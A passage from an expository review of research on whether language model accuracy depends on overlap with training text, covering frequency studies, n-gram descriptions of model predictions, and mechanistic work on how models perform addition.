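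In a harder version, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "times" with "#", so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples. Going from two examples to 16 raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 11.0%, but mainly on common numbers. The accuracy gap between common and rare first numbers grew from 14.1 to 39.6 points. Some of that growth was to be expected, because the gap can't be large when the model gets nearly everything wrong.

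Converting decades to years was the exception. With eight examples, GPT-J was almost perfect, and frequency hardly mattered. The task only requires adding a zero, so GPT-J may have learned a rule that works for any number.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason should not do significantly worse with less frequent numbers. That seems too strict, since someone who knows long multiplication may still answer 12 × 12 from memory and make more mistakes with 17 × 38. GPT-J's lower accuracy with less frequent numbers is good evidence that memory contributes to its answers, but it doesn't show that the model has no procedure at all.

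### Comparing whole benchmarks

Yauney and colleagues tested whether benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are easier when they look more like the training text. They used two training collections, the Pile and C4, and three models of up to seven billion parameters.

They measured similarity in several ways. One measure compared how often token pairs occur in the benchmark and in the training text. Others used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, to measure how close each test question is to the nearest training documents. They also measured the perplexity of the questions and of the correct answers. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability.

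Similarity predicted accuracy when the task stayed the same and only the language changed. Yauney and colleagues also used XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. As they translated more of each item out of English, accuracy tended to decline gradually, at least for languages in the Latin alphabet.

The relationship disappeared on BIG-bench Lite, a mixed collection that includes logic puzzles and film titles written in emoji. None of the measures correlated significantly with accuracy for any model. For Pythia-6.9B, an EleutherAI model, the correlation with the token-pair measure was −0.06, where −1 would be perfect agreement with the hypothesis. Pythia tended to do better on tasks whose correct answers were more surprising as text (a correlation of 0.44), the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

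This is limited evidence against the hypothesis, because the study could easily have missed a real but moderate effect. Yauney and colleagues tested 30 correlations at once, so they rightly set a strict threshold for significance. With fewer than twenty tasks, a correlation has to reach roughly ±0.7 to pass it. The token-pair measure came close for Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, at −0.67 without examples in the prompt and −0.64 with two.

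They also compared questions within each benchmark, so that differences between tasks couldn't affect the result. The questions that Pythia answered correctly were not consistently closer to their nearest document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. But distance to the nearest document measures whether the Pile contains *one* similar document, whereas Razeghi and colleagues counted how often something occurs. A model may need many examples of a fact before it can reproduce it.

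The biggest problem for the hypothesis is that the similarity measures did not significantly correlate with one another. A benchmark can have familiar token pairs and unfamiliar sentence meanings, or the reverse. The claim that a model succeeds on text "similar to its training data" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the kind of similarity.

### Counting the question and the answer together

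A phrase can be common without helping anyone answer a question about it. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, therefore counted how often a phrase from the question and a related phrase from the answer occur in the same document. Their method, the task-gram language model, has five steps:

1. List the n-grams in each question and in its correct answer.
2. Pair the question's n-grams with the answer's n-grams, and keep the pairs whose embeddings are similar enough. For translation, a pair might be "red house" and "maison rouge".
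3. Count how often the two halves of each pair occur in the same document of the training text.
4. Divide that count by the number of times the question's half occurs at all. The result estimates how likely the answer phrase is, given the question phrase.
5. Compare these estimates with the probabilities that a language model gives the same answer phrases when it reads the question.

In an invented example, "wrote Middlemarch" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and shares a document with "George Eliot" 600 times, so the estimate for "George Eliot" is 0.6. The phrase "wrote Kipps" occurs 40 times and shares a document with "H. G. Wells" 8 times, so the estimate for "H. G. Wells" is 0.2. If a language model also gives "George Eliot" the higher probability, its probabilities and the estimates are in the same order. Wang and colleagues measured this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,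 which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

They call a high correlation "distributional memorization" and a low one "distributional generalization". Most of their results come from Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They also checked that long runs of words from the tests did not occur in the Pile.

| Test | Agreement between counts and model probabilities | As the models grew |
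|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 at its strongest | Agreement rose |
| Knowledge questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects | Above 0.25 at its strongest | Agreement fell |
| Reasoning questions from MMLU | Generally weaker | Agreement fell |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | Models wrote more phrase pairs absent from the Pile |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Not significant | The two orders differed more |

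Trivia differs from translation because it depends on facts that nobody can work out from general principles, such as a person's birthday or who wrote *Middlemarch*. A larger model can store more of these associations, so improving at trivia largely means following the training text more closely. A translator, by contrast, can combine familiar words into a sentence that nobody has written before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger models were transferring translation skills between languages.

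The MMLU knowledge questions complicate this because agreement fell on them even though they also require facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that these facts are rarer than trivia. To answer correctly, a model would have to give a rare fact more probability than its count in the training text warrants.

The translation result best distinguishes between the versions of the hypothesis. Once the models were large enough, translation quality rose with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the Pile, even though those counts did not predict the probabilities of particular phrases. This matches the task version's prediction that more text of the right kind improves the skill even if the output does not repeat it. But the comparison covers only six languages, and those with more phrase pairs in the Pile also have more text of other kinds there, which could explain the better translations.

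Wang and colleagues use "generalization" for whatever their counts fail to predict, which can include noise or memorisation of something they did not count. The mathematics result is particularly hard to interpret. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so Wang and colleagues had to score how closely the models' written steps resembled the correct ones. It is odd to say that generalization drove performance on a test that the models almost always failed.

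They also tested a rival measure that predicts each token from the longest preceding string that occurs in the training text. On trivia and MMLU, it never matched the models' probabilities better than the task-gram counts did, and it usually did worse. So the best predictor was an association between two phrases that might be pages apart, rather than a familiar string. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) adds a little evidence about local strings. The rank correlation between Pythia's predictions and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

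### Changing the wording of the test

These counts all leave the frequency confound in place, because common and rare phrases appear in different questions. One way to avoid this is to reword a question without changing its meaning.

Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, did this after measuring the ordinary correlation. They looked up every run of seven tokens in a test item and scored it from 1 to 10 by how often it occurs in the training text. The item's popularity is the average of these scores. In most of their tests, a model chooses between two options, so they compared the popularity of the right option with that of the wrong one. This comparison roughly tests whether an n-gram model would have made the same choice.

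The study tested two Pythia models and two OLMo models, all with public training text, on eight tests. Four are "functional" tests, which require some understanding of the world. In PIQA, for example, a model must choose the physically sensible way to do something. The other four are "formal" tests, in which a model must prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. On PIQA, accuracy was up to 20 points higher for items in the more popular half. On the grammar tests, popularity made little difference.

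Part of that contrast may come from the measure, because popularity can't predict much if nearly every sentence scores low. Few seven-token runs from the grammar sentences are common in the training text. Among items that models got wrong after rewording, the original grammar sentences averaged between about 1.1 and 2.7 on the ten-point popularity scale.

Ruzzetti and colleagues then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The synonyms were usually rarer than the words they replaced. I calculated the last column below, which shows the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy above what guessing would score. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a story passage, guessing is almost never right.

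| Test, Pythia-6.9B | Original | With synonyms | Fall in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 67.1% | 48.9% | 18.2 | 27% |
| PIQA: physical common sense | 75.2% | 62.6% | 12.6 | 50% |
| COPA: likely causes and effects | 80.0% | 58.0% | 22.0 | 73% |
| WinoGrande: what a pronoun refers to | 60.7% | 56.4% | 4.3 | 41% |
| Determiner and noun agreement | 94.5% | 82.2% | 12.2 | 28% |
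| Subject and verb agreement | 87.2% | 74.7% | 12.5 | 34% |
| Pronoun agreement | 74.3% | 66.1% | 8.2 | 34% |
| Verbs and their objects | 81.2% | 70.8% | 10.4 | 33% |

All four models became less accurate on every test, which supports the graded string version. Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls more on functional tests, except WinoGrande. But this pattern depends on how the drop is measured. In percentage points, PIQA and subject-verb agreement fell by almost the same amount. When chance is taken into account, WinoGrande looks more like the other two-option functional tests, and LAMBADA looks like the grammar tests.

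The weak point of the experiment is that a synonym may not fit the sentence. "Construct" can replace "make" when someone makes a table, but not when they make a bed. Ruzzetti and colleagues had another language model check a sample of the altered questions, and it rated the meaning as unchanged in about 95% of them. If that figure is right, altered meanings can't explain falls of 12 to 22 points in accuracy. But a synonym can preserve a question's meaning and still make the wording clumsy enough to be harder for anyone. Testing people on the same altered questions would show how much of the fall is specific to models.

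Ruzzetti and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the tests. They gave each model the first half of an item and measured how well it could reproduce the second half. These scores predicted the model's accuracy no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Familiar wording evidently helps in some way that tests for word-for-word copying don't detect.

Wang and colleagues kept the questions the same but had GPT-4o rewrite the instruction before them to contain either more or fewer n-grams that are common in the training text.

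| Model | Trivia, common wording | Trivia, uncommon wording | Change in points | Mathematics, common wording | Mathematics, uncommon wording | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 17% | 9% | −8.0 | 2.6% | 2.8% | +0.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B, instruction-tuned | 23.5% | 23.2% | −0.3 | 6.3% | 7.3% | +1.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 28.7% | 23.2% | −5.5 | 2.7% | 2.8% | +0.1 |
| OLMo 7B | 36.4% | 29.8% | −6.6 | 2.5% | 3.1% | +0.6 |
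| OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | 29% | 10% | −19.0 | 6.3% | 7.9% | +1.6 |

Wang and colleagues infer that models do better on trivia when the instruction resembles the training text, and better on mathematics when it doesn't. The trivia differences are large for four of the five models. The mathematics differences are tiny. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems, so 0.1 of a percentage point is one or two problems. Wang and colleagues also report only one instruction of each kind for each test. Two instructions can differ in clarity as well as in n-gram counts, and because the difference for the instruction-tuned OLMo is 19 points, I suspect that its uncommon instruction was simply bad.

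### Changing the training text

The opposite approach is to keep the test questions fixed and train models on different text. This removes the frequency confound in its original form, because a question about magnets is the same whichever text a model learned from. Yauney and colleagues had suggested such an experiment, and Kim, Chung and colleagues ran it in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026).

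Their measure is the cross-entropy between the words of a benchmark and the words of a training text. It is the average surprise of the benchmark's words to someone who knows only how common each word is in the training text. If a word makes up 1/8 of that text, its surprise is 3 bits, because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. Each halving of the word's frequency adds one bit. In symbols,

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

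where Q(w) is the word's share of the benchmark, P(w) is its share of the training text, and the sum runs over all the benchmark's words.

Take a tiny benchmark with only three different words and two possible training texts:

| Word | Share of benchmark | Share of text A | Surprise | Share of text B | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| magnet | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/16 | 4 bits |
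| attracts | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/16 | 4 bits |

The cross-entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 3 = 2 bits for text A and 2.5 bits for text B. Text A matches the benchmark better, so a model trained on it should score higher. The measure uses n-grams with n = 1, so it ignores word order.

Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch, with up to 3.4 billion parameters, on samples of different public collections of web text. The training procedure and the number of tokens were the same for each collection. For their largest models, two of the benchmarks came out like this:

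| Training text | School science (ARC-Easy), cross-entropy | Accuracy | Physical common sense (PIQA), cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages) | 11.19 | 73.7% | 11.62 | 75.1% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2% | 11.49 | 75.9% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8% | 11.39 | 76.3% |

FineWeb-Edu was best for science and worst for physical common sense, so the result isn't just that some collections are better overall. The collections differed in how often the benchmark words occurred, but each contained nearly all of them, so the models didn't lack vocabulary.

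Ranking these three collections by cross-entropy gave the same order as the models' accuracy on all nine benchmarks. The same measure with pairs of words matched the accuracy order on seven. The nine matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because only three different orders occur among them, and five benchmarks on science or academic subjects share one of those orders. On one of those five, MMLU, all three models scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give. When Kim and colleagues added a fourth collection for their smallest models, cross-entropy ranked it and C4 in the wrong order for SWAG, a test of what happens next in a described scene.

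These collections also differ in subject, style and quality, so Kim and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment within single collections. They chose seven target benchmarks and ranked every document in DCLM by how removing it would change the collection's cross-entropy with those benchmarks. They kept the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the documents and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the target benchmarks rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 points per bit of cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. In FineWeb-Edu, the gain on the target benchmarks was about 8 points per bit, and most of it came from discarding the lowest-ranked fifth of the documents.

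To test whether the overlap in words was what helped, Kim and colleagues compared their filter with two other ways of selecting documents from DCLM for the same targets. DSIR matches words and word pairs, while BETR chooses documents whose embeddings are close to those of the benchmark questions.

| Selection from DCLM, 1.3-billion-parameter model | Cross-entropy with targets | Accuracy on targets | Accuracy on four other tests |
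|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.17 | 58.9% | 46.6% |
| DSIR | 11.08 | 59.9% | 43.8% |
| BETR | 11.08 | 63.0% | 41.4% |
| Cross-entropy filter | 10.92 | 62.5% | 46.2% |

DSIR and BETR reached the same cross-entropy, but their accuracy on the targets differed by three points. BETR matched the cross-entropy filter here with much less word overlap. At 3.3 billion parameters the filter led by 66.3% to 65.5%, which is still a small difference given the gap in overlap. Documents can evidently help because of their subject matter, and word counts are one rough way to find such documents.

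Kim and colleagues also selected documents for a separate group of three benchmarks. Models trained on these documents scored higher on that group than models trained on randomly selected documents, by 1.2 points with DCLM and 1.9 with FineWeb-Edu. But the documents selected for the original seven benchmarks raised accuracy on the new group by similar amounts, so part of the benefit wasn't specific to the words that Kim and colleagues had tried to match.

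Leaked test questions explain only a little of the gain. It fell from 4.1 points to 3.4 when data selection and training were repeated without the DCLM documents that shared a run of 13 words with the benchmarks.

Cross-entropy did not predict accuracy on grammar or arithmetic, as expected, since it ignores word order and multi-step calculation. DCLM was the collection whose words best matched a grammar test, but the model trained on it scored 61% on that test, compared with about 80% for each of the others. The arithmetic scores were all close to guessing, so they provide little evidence either way.

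Kim and colleagues mostly scored their models by which of several given answers the model assigned the highest probability. This kind of test probably favours familiar wording more than a test in which the model works out its own answer. They did not test whether the effect persists after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Why the results differ

The experiments answer several different questions, and a "yes" to one of them is compatible with a "no" to another.

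| What researchers compared | Did similarity predict accuracy? | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with common and rare numbers (Razeghi) | Yes, strongly | Nothing |
| Different benchmarks (Yauney) | Not reliably | Nothing |
| Questions near to and far from any one document (Yauney) | No | Nothing |
| The same task in several languages (Yauney) | Yes | The language of the test |
| Questions with common and rare phrase pairs (Wang) | Yes, in large enough models | Nothing |
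| The same questions with synonyms (Ruzzetti) | Yes | The words of the test |
| The same benchmarks after different training (Kim) | Yes, except for grammar and arithmetic | The training text |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether results are compared across benchmarks or within one. Benchmarks vary enormously in difficulty for reasons unrelated to wording. For example, a logic puzzle can be hard even when it is written in plain English. These differences can easily hide an effect of resemblance to the training text. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing models only within one benchmark, and they warn that cross-entropy values from different benchmarks are not comparable.

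The result also depends on how overlap is measured. Kim and colleagues found that reweighting the same word counts to give rare words more importance reduced the number of correct orderings from nine to one. A better test is therefore to choose the measure in advance and apply it to new benchmarks.

The frequency confound remains in the observational studies. Famous authors appear in many documents, but questions about them may also be easier. Experiments reduce this problem but introduce others. Translation makes the tasks rarer as well as the words, synonyms can make a sentence clumsy, and selecting documents by their words also selects them by subject. Wang and colleagues estimated which training documents most influenced the models' answers, and found that documents containing both halves of a phrase pair had more influence than documents containing only the answer's half. But they calculated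 this from the models' internal adjustments during training and did not retrain the models without those documents.

Together, the intervention experiments are good evidence that familiar wording raises accuracy in base models of this size. They are much weaker evidence about whether the models needed familiar strings or familiar content, because a text that uses a benchmark's vocabulary usually discusses its subject too. Kim and colleagues propose testing paraphrases to find out how much their effect depends on exact wording, which would help separate the two.

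## How far n-gram rules describe what a model computes

Overlap with the training text can predict which questions a model gets right without explaining how the model answers them. A more direct test is whether n-gram counts from that text can reproduce the model's predictions, token by token. For small models they often can. But two systems can make the same predictions in different ways, and studies of how models add numbers have found internal steps that don't look like n-gram counting.

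### Many rules from one context

An ordinary n-gram model uses only the last few tokens. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses more flexible rules. For each token in the context, which is the text so far, a rule can keep the token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. The counting then works as in any n-gram model, but with the resulting pattern in place of an exact run of tokens.

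Suppose the context is "the tired dog" and the entire training text is:

- the tired dog slept
- then the tired dog slept
- the old dog slept
- the brown dog barked
- the furry dog barked
- the dog barked
- my dog barked
- the grey cat purred

Dropping "tired" leaves the pattern "the dog", which occurs once. Replacing "tired" with a wildcard gives "the ? dog", which matches five of the sentences. Suppose a language model trained on this text gives "slept" a probability of 70% and "barked" 30%.

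| Rule | Pattern | "slept" | "barked" | Largest difference from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every token | the tired dog | 100% | 0% | 30 points |
| Drop "tired" | the dog | 0% | 100% | 70 points |
| Wildcard for "tired" | the ? dog | 60% | 40% | 10 points |
| Keep only "dog" | dog | 43% | 57% | 27 points |

The wildcard rule comes closest to the model, and both rank "slept" first. With three tokens of context, there are 13 distinct rules, including one that uses only each word's overall frequency, and none of the other nine comes closer here. With seven tokens, there are 378.

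### What the 79% and 68% measure

Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. For each token in a set of unseen texts, Nguyen found the n-gram rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule and the model had the same top prediction for 79% of tokens in the stories and 68% in the Wikipedia articles.

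These figures depend heavily on how freely the rule can be chosen. All rules in this table use at most seven tokens of context.

| How Nguyen chose the rule | Agreement, TinyStories | Agreement, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longest run of final tokens that occurs in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| The best-fitting run of final tokens, of any length | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, but the rule may also drop tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
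| The same, but the rule may also use wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the top row describes a procedure that could predict what the model will do. In the other rows, the rule is chosen after the model's prediction is known, and it can change with every token. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation, which would also require specifying in advance which rule applies.

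Nguyen points out that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own word, would agree with the model's top prediction 100% of the time. But those rules would match the model's other probabilities poorly. When the model splits its probability about evenly between two words, a rule that gives all of it to one word is off by about 50 points. Nguyen's rules come closer than that. With seven tokens of context, the largest difference between the best rule and the model averaged 17 points on the stories and 15 on Wikipedia. Having 378 rules to choose from clearly helps, but it doesn't fully explain the agreement.

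Nguyen also trained five copies of the story model on the same text in different orders. When the copies made nearly the same prediction, some n-gram rule usually came close to it, even if the context was rare, but the rules fitted badly when the copies differed. This suggests that n-gram statistics account for much of what a small model learns reliably, and that the frequency of a context is not enough to identify all of it.

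However, agreement with the rules is a poor guide to how good a model is. Nguyen trained models of three sizes on Wikipedia. From the smallest to the largest, the share of tokens predicted correctly rose from 50.0% to 54.9%, but agreement with the best rule stayed at about 68%. The agreement figure doesn't show whether the larger model followed better rules or improved in ways that no rule describes.

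Nguyen expects n-gram rules to fall short on harder requests, such as writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. The rules also don't cover learning from examples in the prompt, such as the altered sums that Bonial and colleagues gave their models, because the training text doesn't contain the relevant pattern.

### One formula at every stage of training

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided choosing a new rule for each token. They used one formula for all the words they tested:

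log P(word) ≈ a + b × log(word frequency) + c × log(5-gram probability) + d × (similarity to the context)

Similarity to the context uses embeddings to measure how close the word's meaning is to the meanings of the words before it. Michaelov and colleagues fitted the weights a, b, c and d separately to each checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training. They had 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The more than 110,000 test words came from sentences that did not occur in the models' training text.

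The measure of fit is the share of the variation in the models' log probabilities that the formula explains. At 100%, the formula would reproduce every log probability exactly, and at 0% it would do no better than predicting the average for every word. The highest figure was 98%, but it comes from very early in training.

| Stage of training | What happens to the weights | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
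| Early | The weight on word frequency rises to its peak | Peaks at 86% to 98%, depending on the model |
| Middle | The weight moves from word frequency to 5-gram probability | Falls sharply |
| Late | The weights settle | Levels off, and stays above 50% even for the largest models |

The n-gram description fits best when models can do very little, and the fit worsens as they become useful. At the peak, a model has learned little more than which words are common, so a formula containing word frequency describes it well. Michaelov and colleagues report that benchmark scores mostly rise after the models have learned 5-grams. The fit falls furthest in the largest Pythia models, which also begin to outscore the smaller ones late in training.

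N-gram rules are still useful for describing models, because half of the variation is a lot for three simple predictors to explain. Fully trained models also still give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justify. This tendency supports the graded string version of the hypothesis and resembles McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 replaced unusual words with ordinary ones. Models may also have to learn 5-grams before they can learn anything more complicated. Michaelov and colleagues raise this as an open question, since they observed the order of learning but did not try to change it.

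They also repeated the analysis with n-gram counts from a different collection of text. For models trained on the Pile, for example, they used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The fit barely changed, which makes it harder to interpret as dependence on a model's *own* training text. Common English phrases are common in both collections, so the formula may reflect general patterns of English.

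### Why agreement does not show a shared mechanism

Any two good predictors of the same text will agree much of the time because both are often right. If each predicts 70% of tokens correctly, both must be correct on at least 40% of them, however they work. They will also share some wrong guesses. In one of Nguyen's stories, a character called Roxy "loved to climb", but both the model and the best rule predicted "play". Anyone who has read a lot of children's stories might also have guessed "play".

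Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV. A transformer can look back at each earlier token, whereas the other two carry forward a running summary of the text. From the 80th training step onwards, the log probabilities from any two of the networks had a correlation of at least 0.93. Since networks with such different designs can agree this closely, agreement between a network and a table of counts is weak evidence that the network contains such a table.

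An average over tokens also weights every token equally, even though some tokens matter more to a task than others. In the sentence "Mia had 36 apples and bought 59 more, so now she has 95 apples," an n-gram rule might well predict "she", "has" and the final "apples". It is very unlikely to get "95" from counts of the preceding words, and "95" is the only token that shows whether the model can add. A rule could therefore match the model on every other token and still fail the task.

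Researchers can look for n-gram statistics inside a model as well as in its output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes probes, which are small formulas fitted to read a quantity from a model's internal numbers. The probes used this identity:

log P(word, given the previous word) = log P(word) + association between the two words

The word's overall frequency was the easiest quantity to read. The association was much harder to read than the combined probability on the left. So models hold n-gram statistics in a readable form, but part of what looks like knowledge of word pairs may be knowledge of single words. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses that information. To test that, researchers have to change the internal numbers and see whether the output changes.

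### How models add: many small rules

Addition suits this kind of experiment because every sum has one right answer and researchers know several ways to reach it. A model using pure string retrieval would find "36 + 59 =" in memory and continue with whatever followed it. The method taught in school adds digit by digit and carries the one.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do neither. They studied four models, including GPT-J, which Razeghi and colleagues had also tested. To find which parts of a model matter, they mainly used patching, in which they ran the model on one problem, replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another problem, and observed how the answer changed. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the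 neurons in a layer, were enough for most of the arithmetic. A neuron here is a single internal number that becomes large when certain patterns are present.

Many of these neurons followed simple rules. For the problem 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all 31 numbers in that range more likely. Another neuron might respond to answers ending in 8, and only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both rules. Each neuron adds a little support for the numbers that fit its rule, and the right answer becomes the most likely because it fits the most rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

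They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. The model's mistakes are also consistent with it relying on these neurons. The problems it got wrong had no fewer relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

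One weakness, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, is that they looked for types of rule that people can recognise. Neurons that appear to follow separate rules might be parts of a more organised method that is harder to see when examining one neuron at a time.

### How models add: numbers on circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found signs of such a method by first examining how models represent numbers. In GPT-J and two other models, the internal representation of a number has one part that increases steadily with the number's size and several parts that go around in circles, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 are all at the same point, just as 6 o'clock is at the same point on a clock face every day.

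To add two numbers on a circle, a model can start at one and rotate by the other. These are the positions for 36 + 59:

| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95, or 195, and so on |

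In principle, the largest circle is almost enough to determine the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle that repeats every 10, they are 36 degrees apart, so a small error is much less likely to change the last digit. Combining the circles gives an answer that is about the right size and has the right last digit.

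*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same method in a tiny network trained only on clock-style sums. Researchers could work out much more of that network's calculation than of GPT-J's. Finding something similar in GPT-J is more surprising because it learned from ordinary text.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J uses the circles. They gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced its internal representation of that number with one rebuilt from only the circles and the steady part, set to the original number. At best, this restored 86% as much support for the original answer as putting back the model's full representation did. But they could not isolate the step that turns the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum. They suspect that the model uses the formula

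cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

because it gives the position after a rotation, but this remains a guess. The best evidence is for the numbers that go in and the sum that comes out, with a gap in between.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work on addition into an algorithm camp and a heuristics camp, but the two overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers is one of Nikankin's heuristics, but it also detects a number's position on the circle that repeats every 2. The disagreement is partly about whether to call a set of such neurons one method or many.

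### One sum through two pathways

The same division between size and last digit appears in a more capable model. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, cite work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found separate pathways for the rough size of an answer and for its final digit. For 36 + 59, they work roughly like this:

1. The model registers 36 and 59 both as approximate sizes and as numbers that end in 6 and 9.
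2. One pathway combines the approximate sizes and arrives at a total of around 92.
3. The other pathway combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "the answer ends in 5".
4. The two results together favour 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Step 3 is a lookup. The model has apparently memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Suppressing the "ends in 6" signal changed the answer to 98, which is close to the right answer but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. If the model had also memorised the string "36 + 59 = 95", that evidently wasn't enough to keep the answer correct.

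The part that combines 6 and 9 also becomes active in text that does not look like a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, one observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. The table contains no plus sign and no "36 + 59" to match. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one. That description does not match the pathways, so it may have come from explanations in the training text.

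Baeumel and colleagues produced a similar effect in Llama 3 and two other model families. They identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. While a model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer became 573, which combines the first two digits of 578 with the last digit of 773 and does not appear in a stored copy of either sum.

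The swap often failed, though. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds, and the rates for the 70-billion-parameter version were lower. The groups also contained about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers of the smaller model. The main experiments used only sums without carrying, so they didn't test the cases where the digits can't be handled separately.

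### Six months after August

A model that has a general way to add should use it for questions with different wording. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not count around a circle of 12 months, even though it represents the months in a circle.

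Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching in both directions. When they copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the internal result of the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never answered with a month. The same 28 neurons took part in sums, months, weekdays and hours of the day.

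This is the clearest evidence here against string retrieval. "Six months after August" and "6 + 8 =" share no words or symbols, and neither do their answers. String matching alone would not explain why the model handles both with the same neurons. The shared neurons also give some physical support to Cunningham's decomposition clause, since the model splits the month question into two more familiar ones, adding and naming a month.

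The split can also explain some failures. The model gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", but in 63% of the patching tests with such questions, the internal result was the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those tests, the model had done the addition but failed to convert the sum into a month, so its final answer alone would have suggested that it couldn't add.

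### Between retrieval and an algorithm

The method found in these studies is somewhere between retrieval and an algorithm. The model combines memorised facts about digits and approximate sizes to answer sums that it need not have seen. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but only 100 pairs of final digits. Storing the pairs takes far less memory than storing the sums, and it works in any sentence where the model detects that it should add.

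On the other hand, a proper algorithm for addition should work on numbers of any length and almost never fail. GPT-J got only 80.5% of those 10,000 sums right, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models were less accurate on larger numbers. Approximate signals that usually combine to give the right answer would produce such errors.

For addition, the strong string version of the hypothesis is wrong about both the mechanism and the results. The evidence is still consistent with the task version, because few tasks are more common in print than adding small numbers. It is also consistent with the graded string version, because Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J added common numbers more accurately than rare ones, even though it has an internal mechanism for adding. Its representations of rare numbers might be less precise, or it might use memorized answers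 to some common sums alongside its general method.

The patching experiments can't easily decide between these explanations, because Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, patched only problems the models had answered correctly. That makes sense for studying how a method works, but it leaves out many of the cases where rarity hurts performance. A better test would trace common and rare sums of about the same size, including those the model gets wrong.

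## When resemblance does not lie in shared strings

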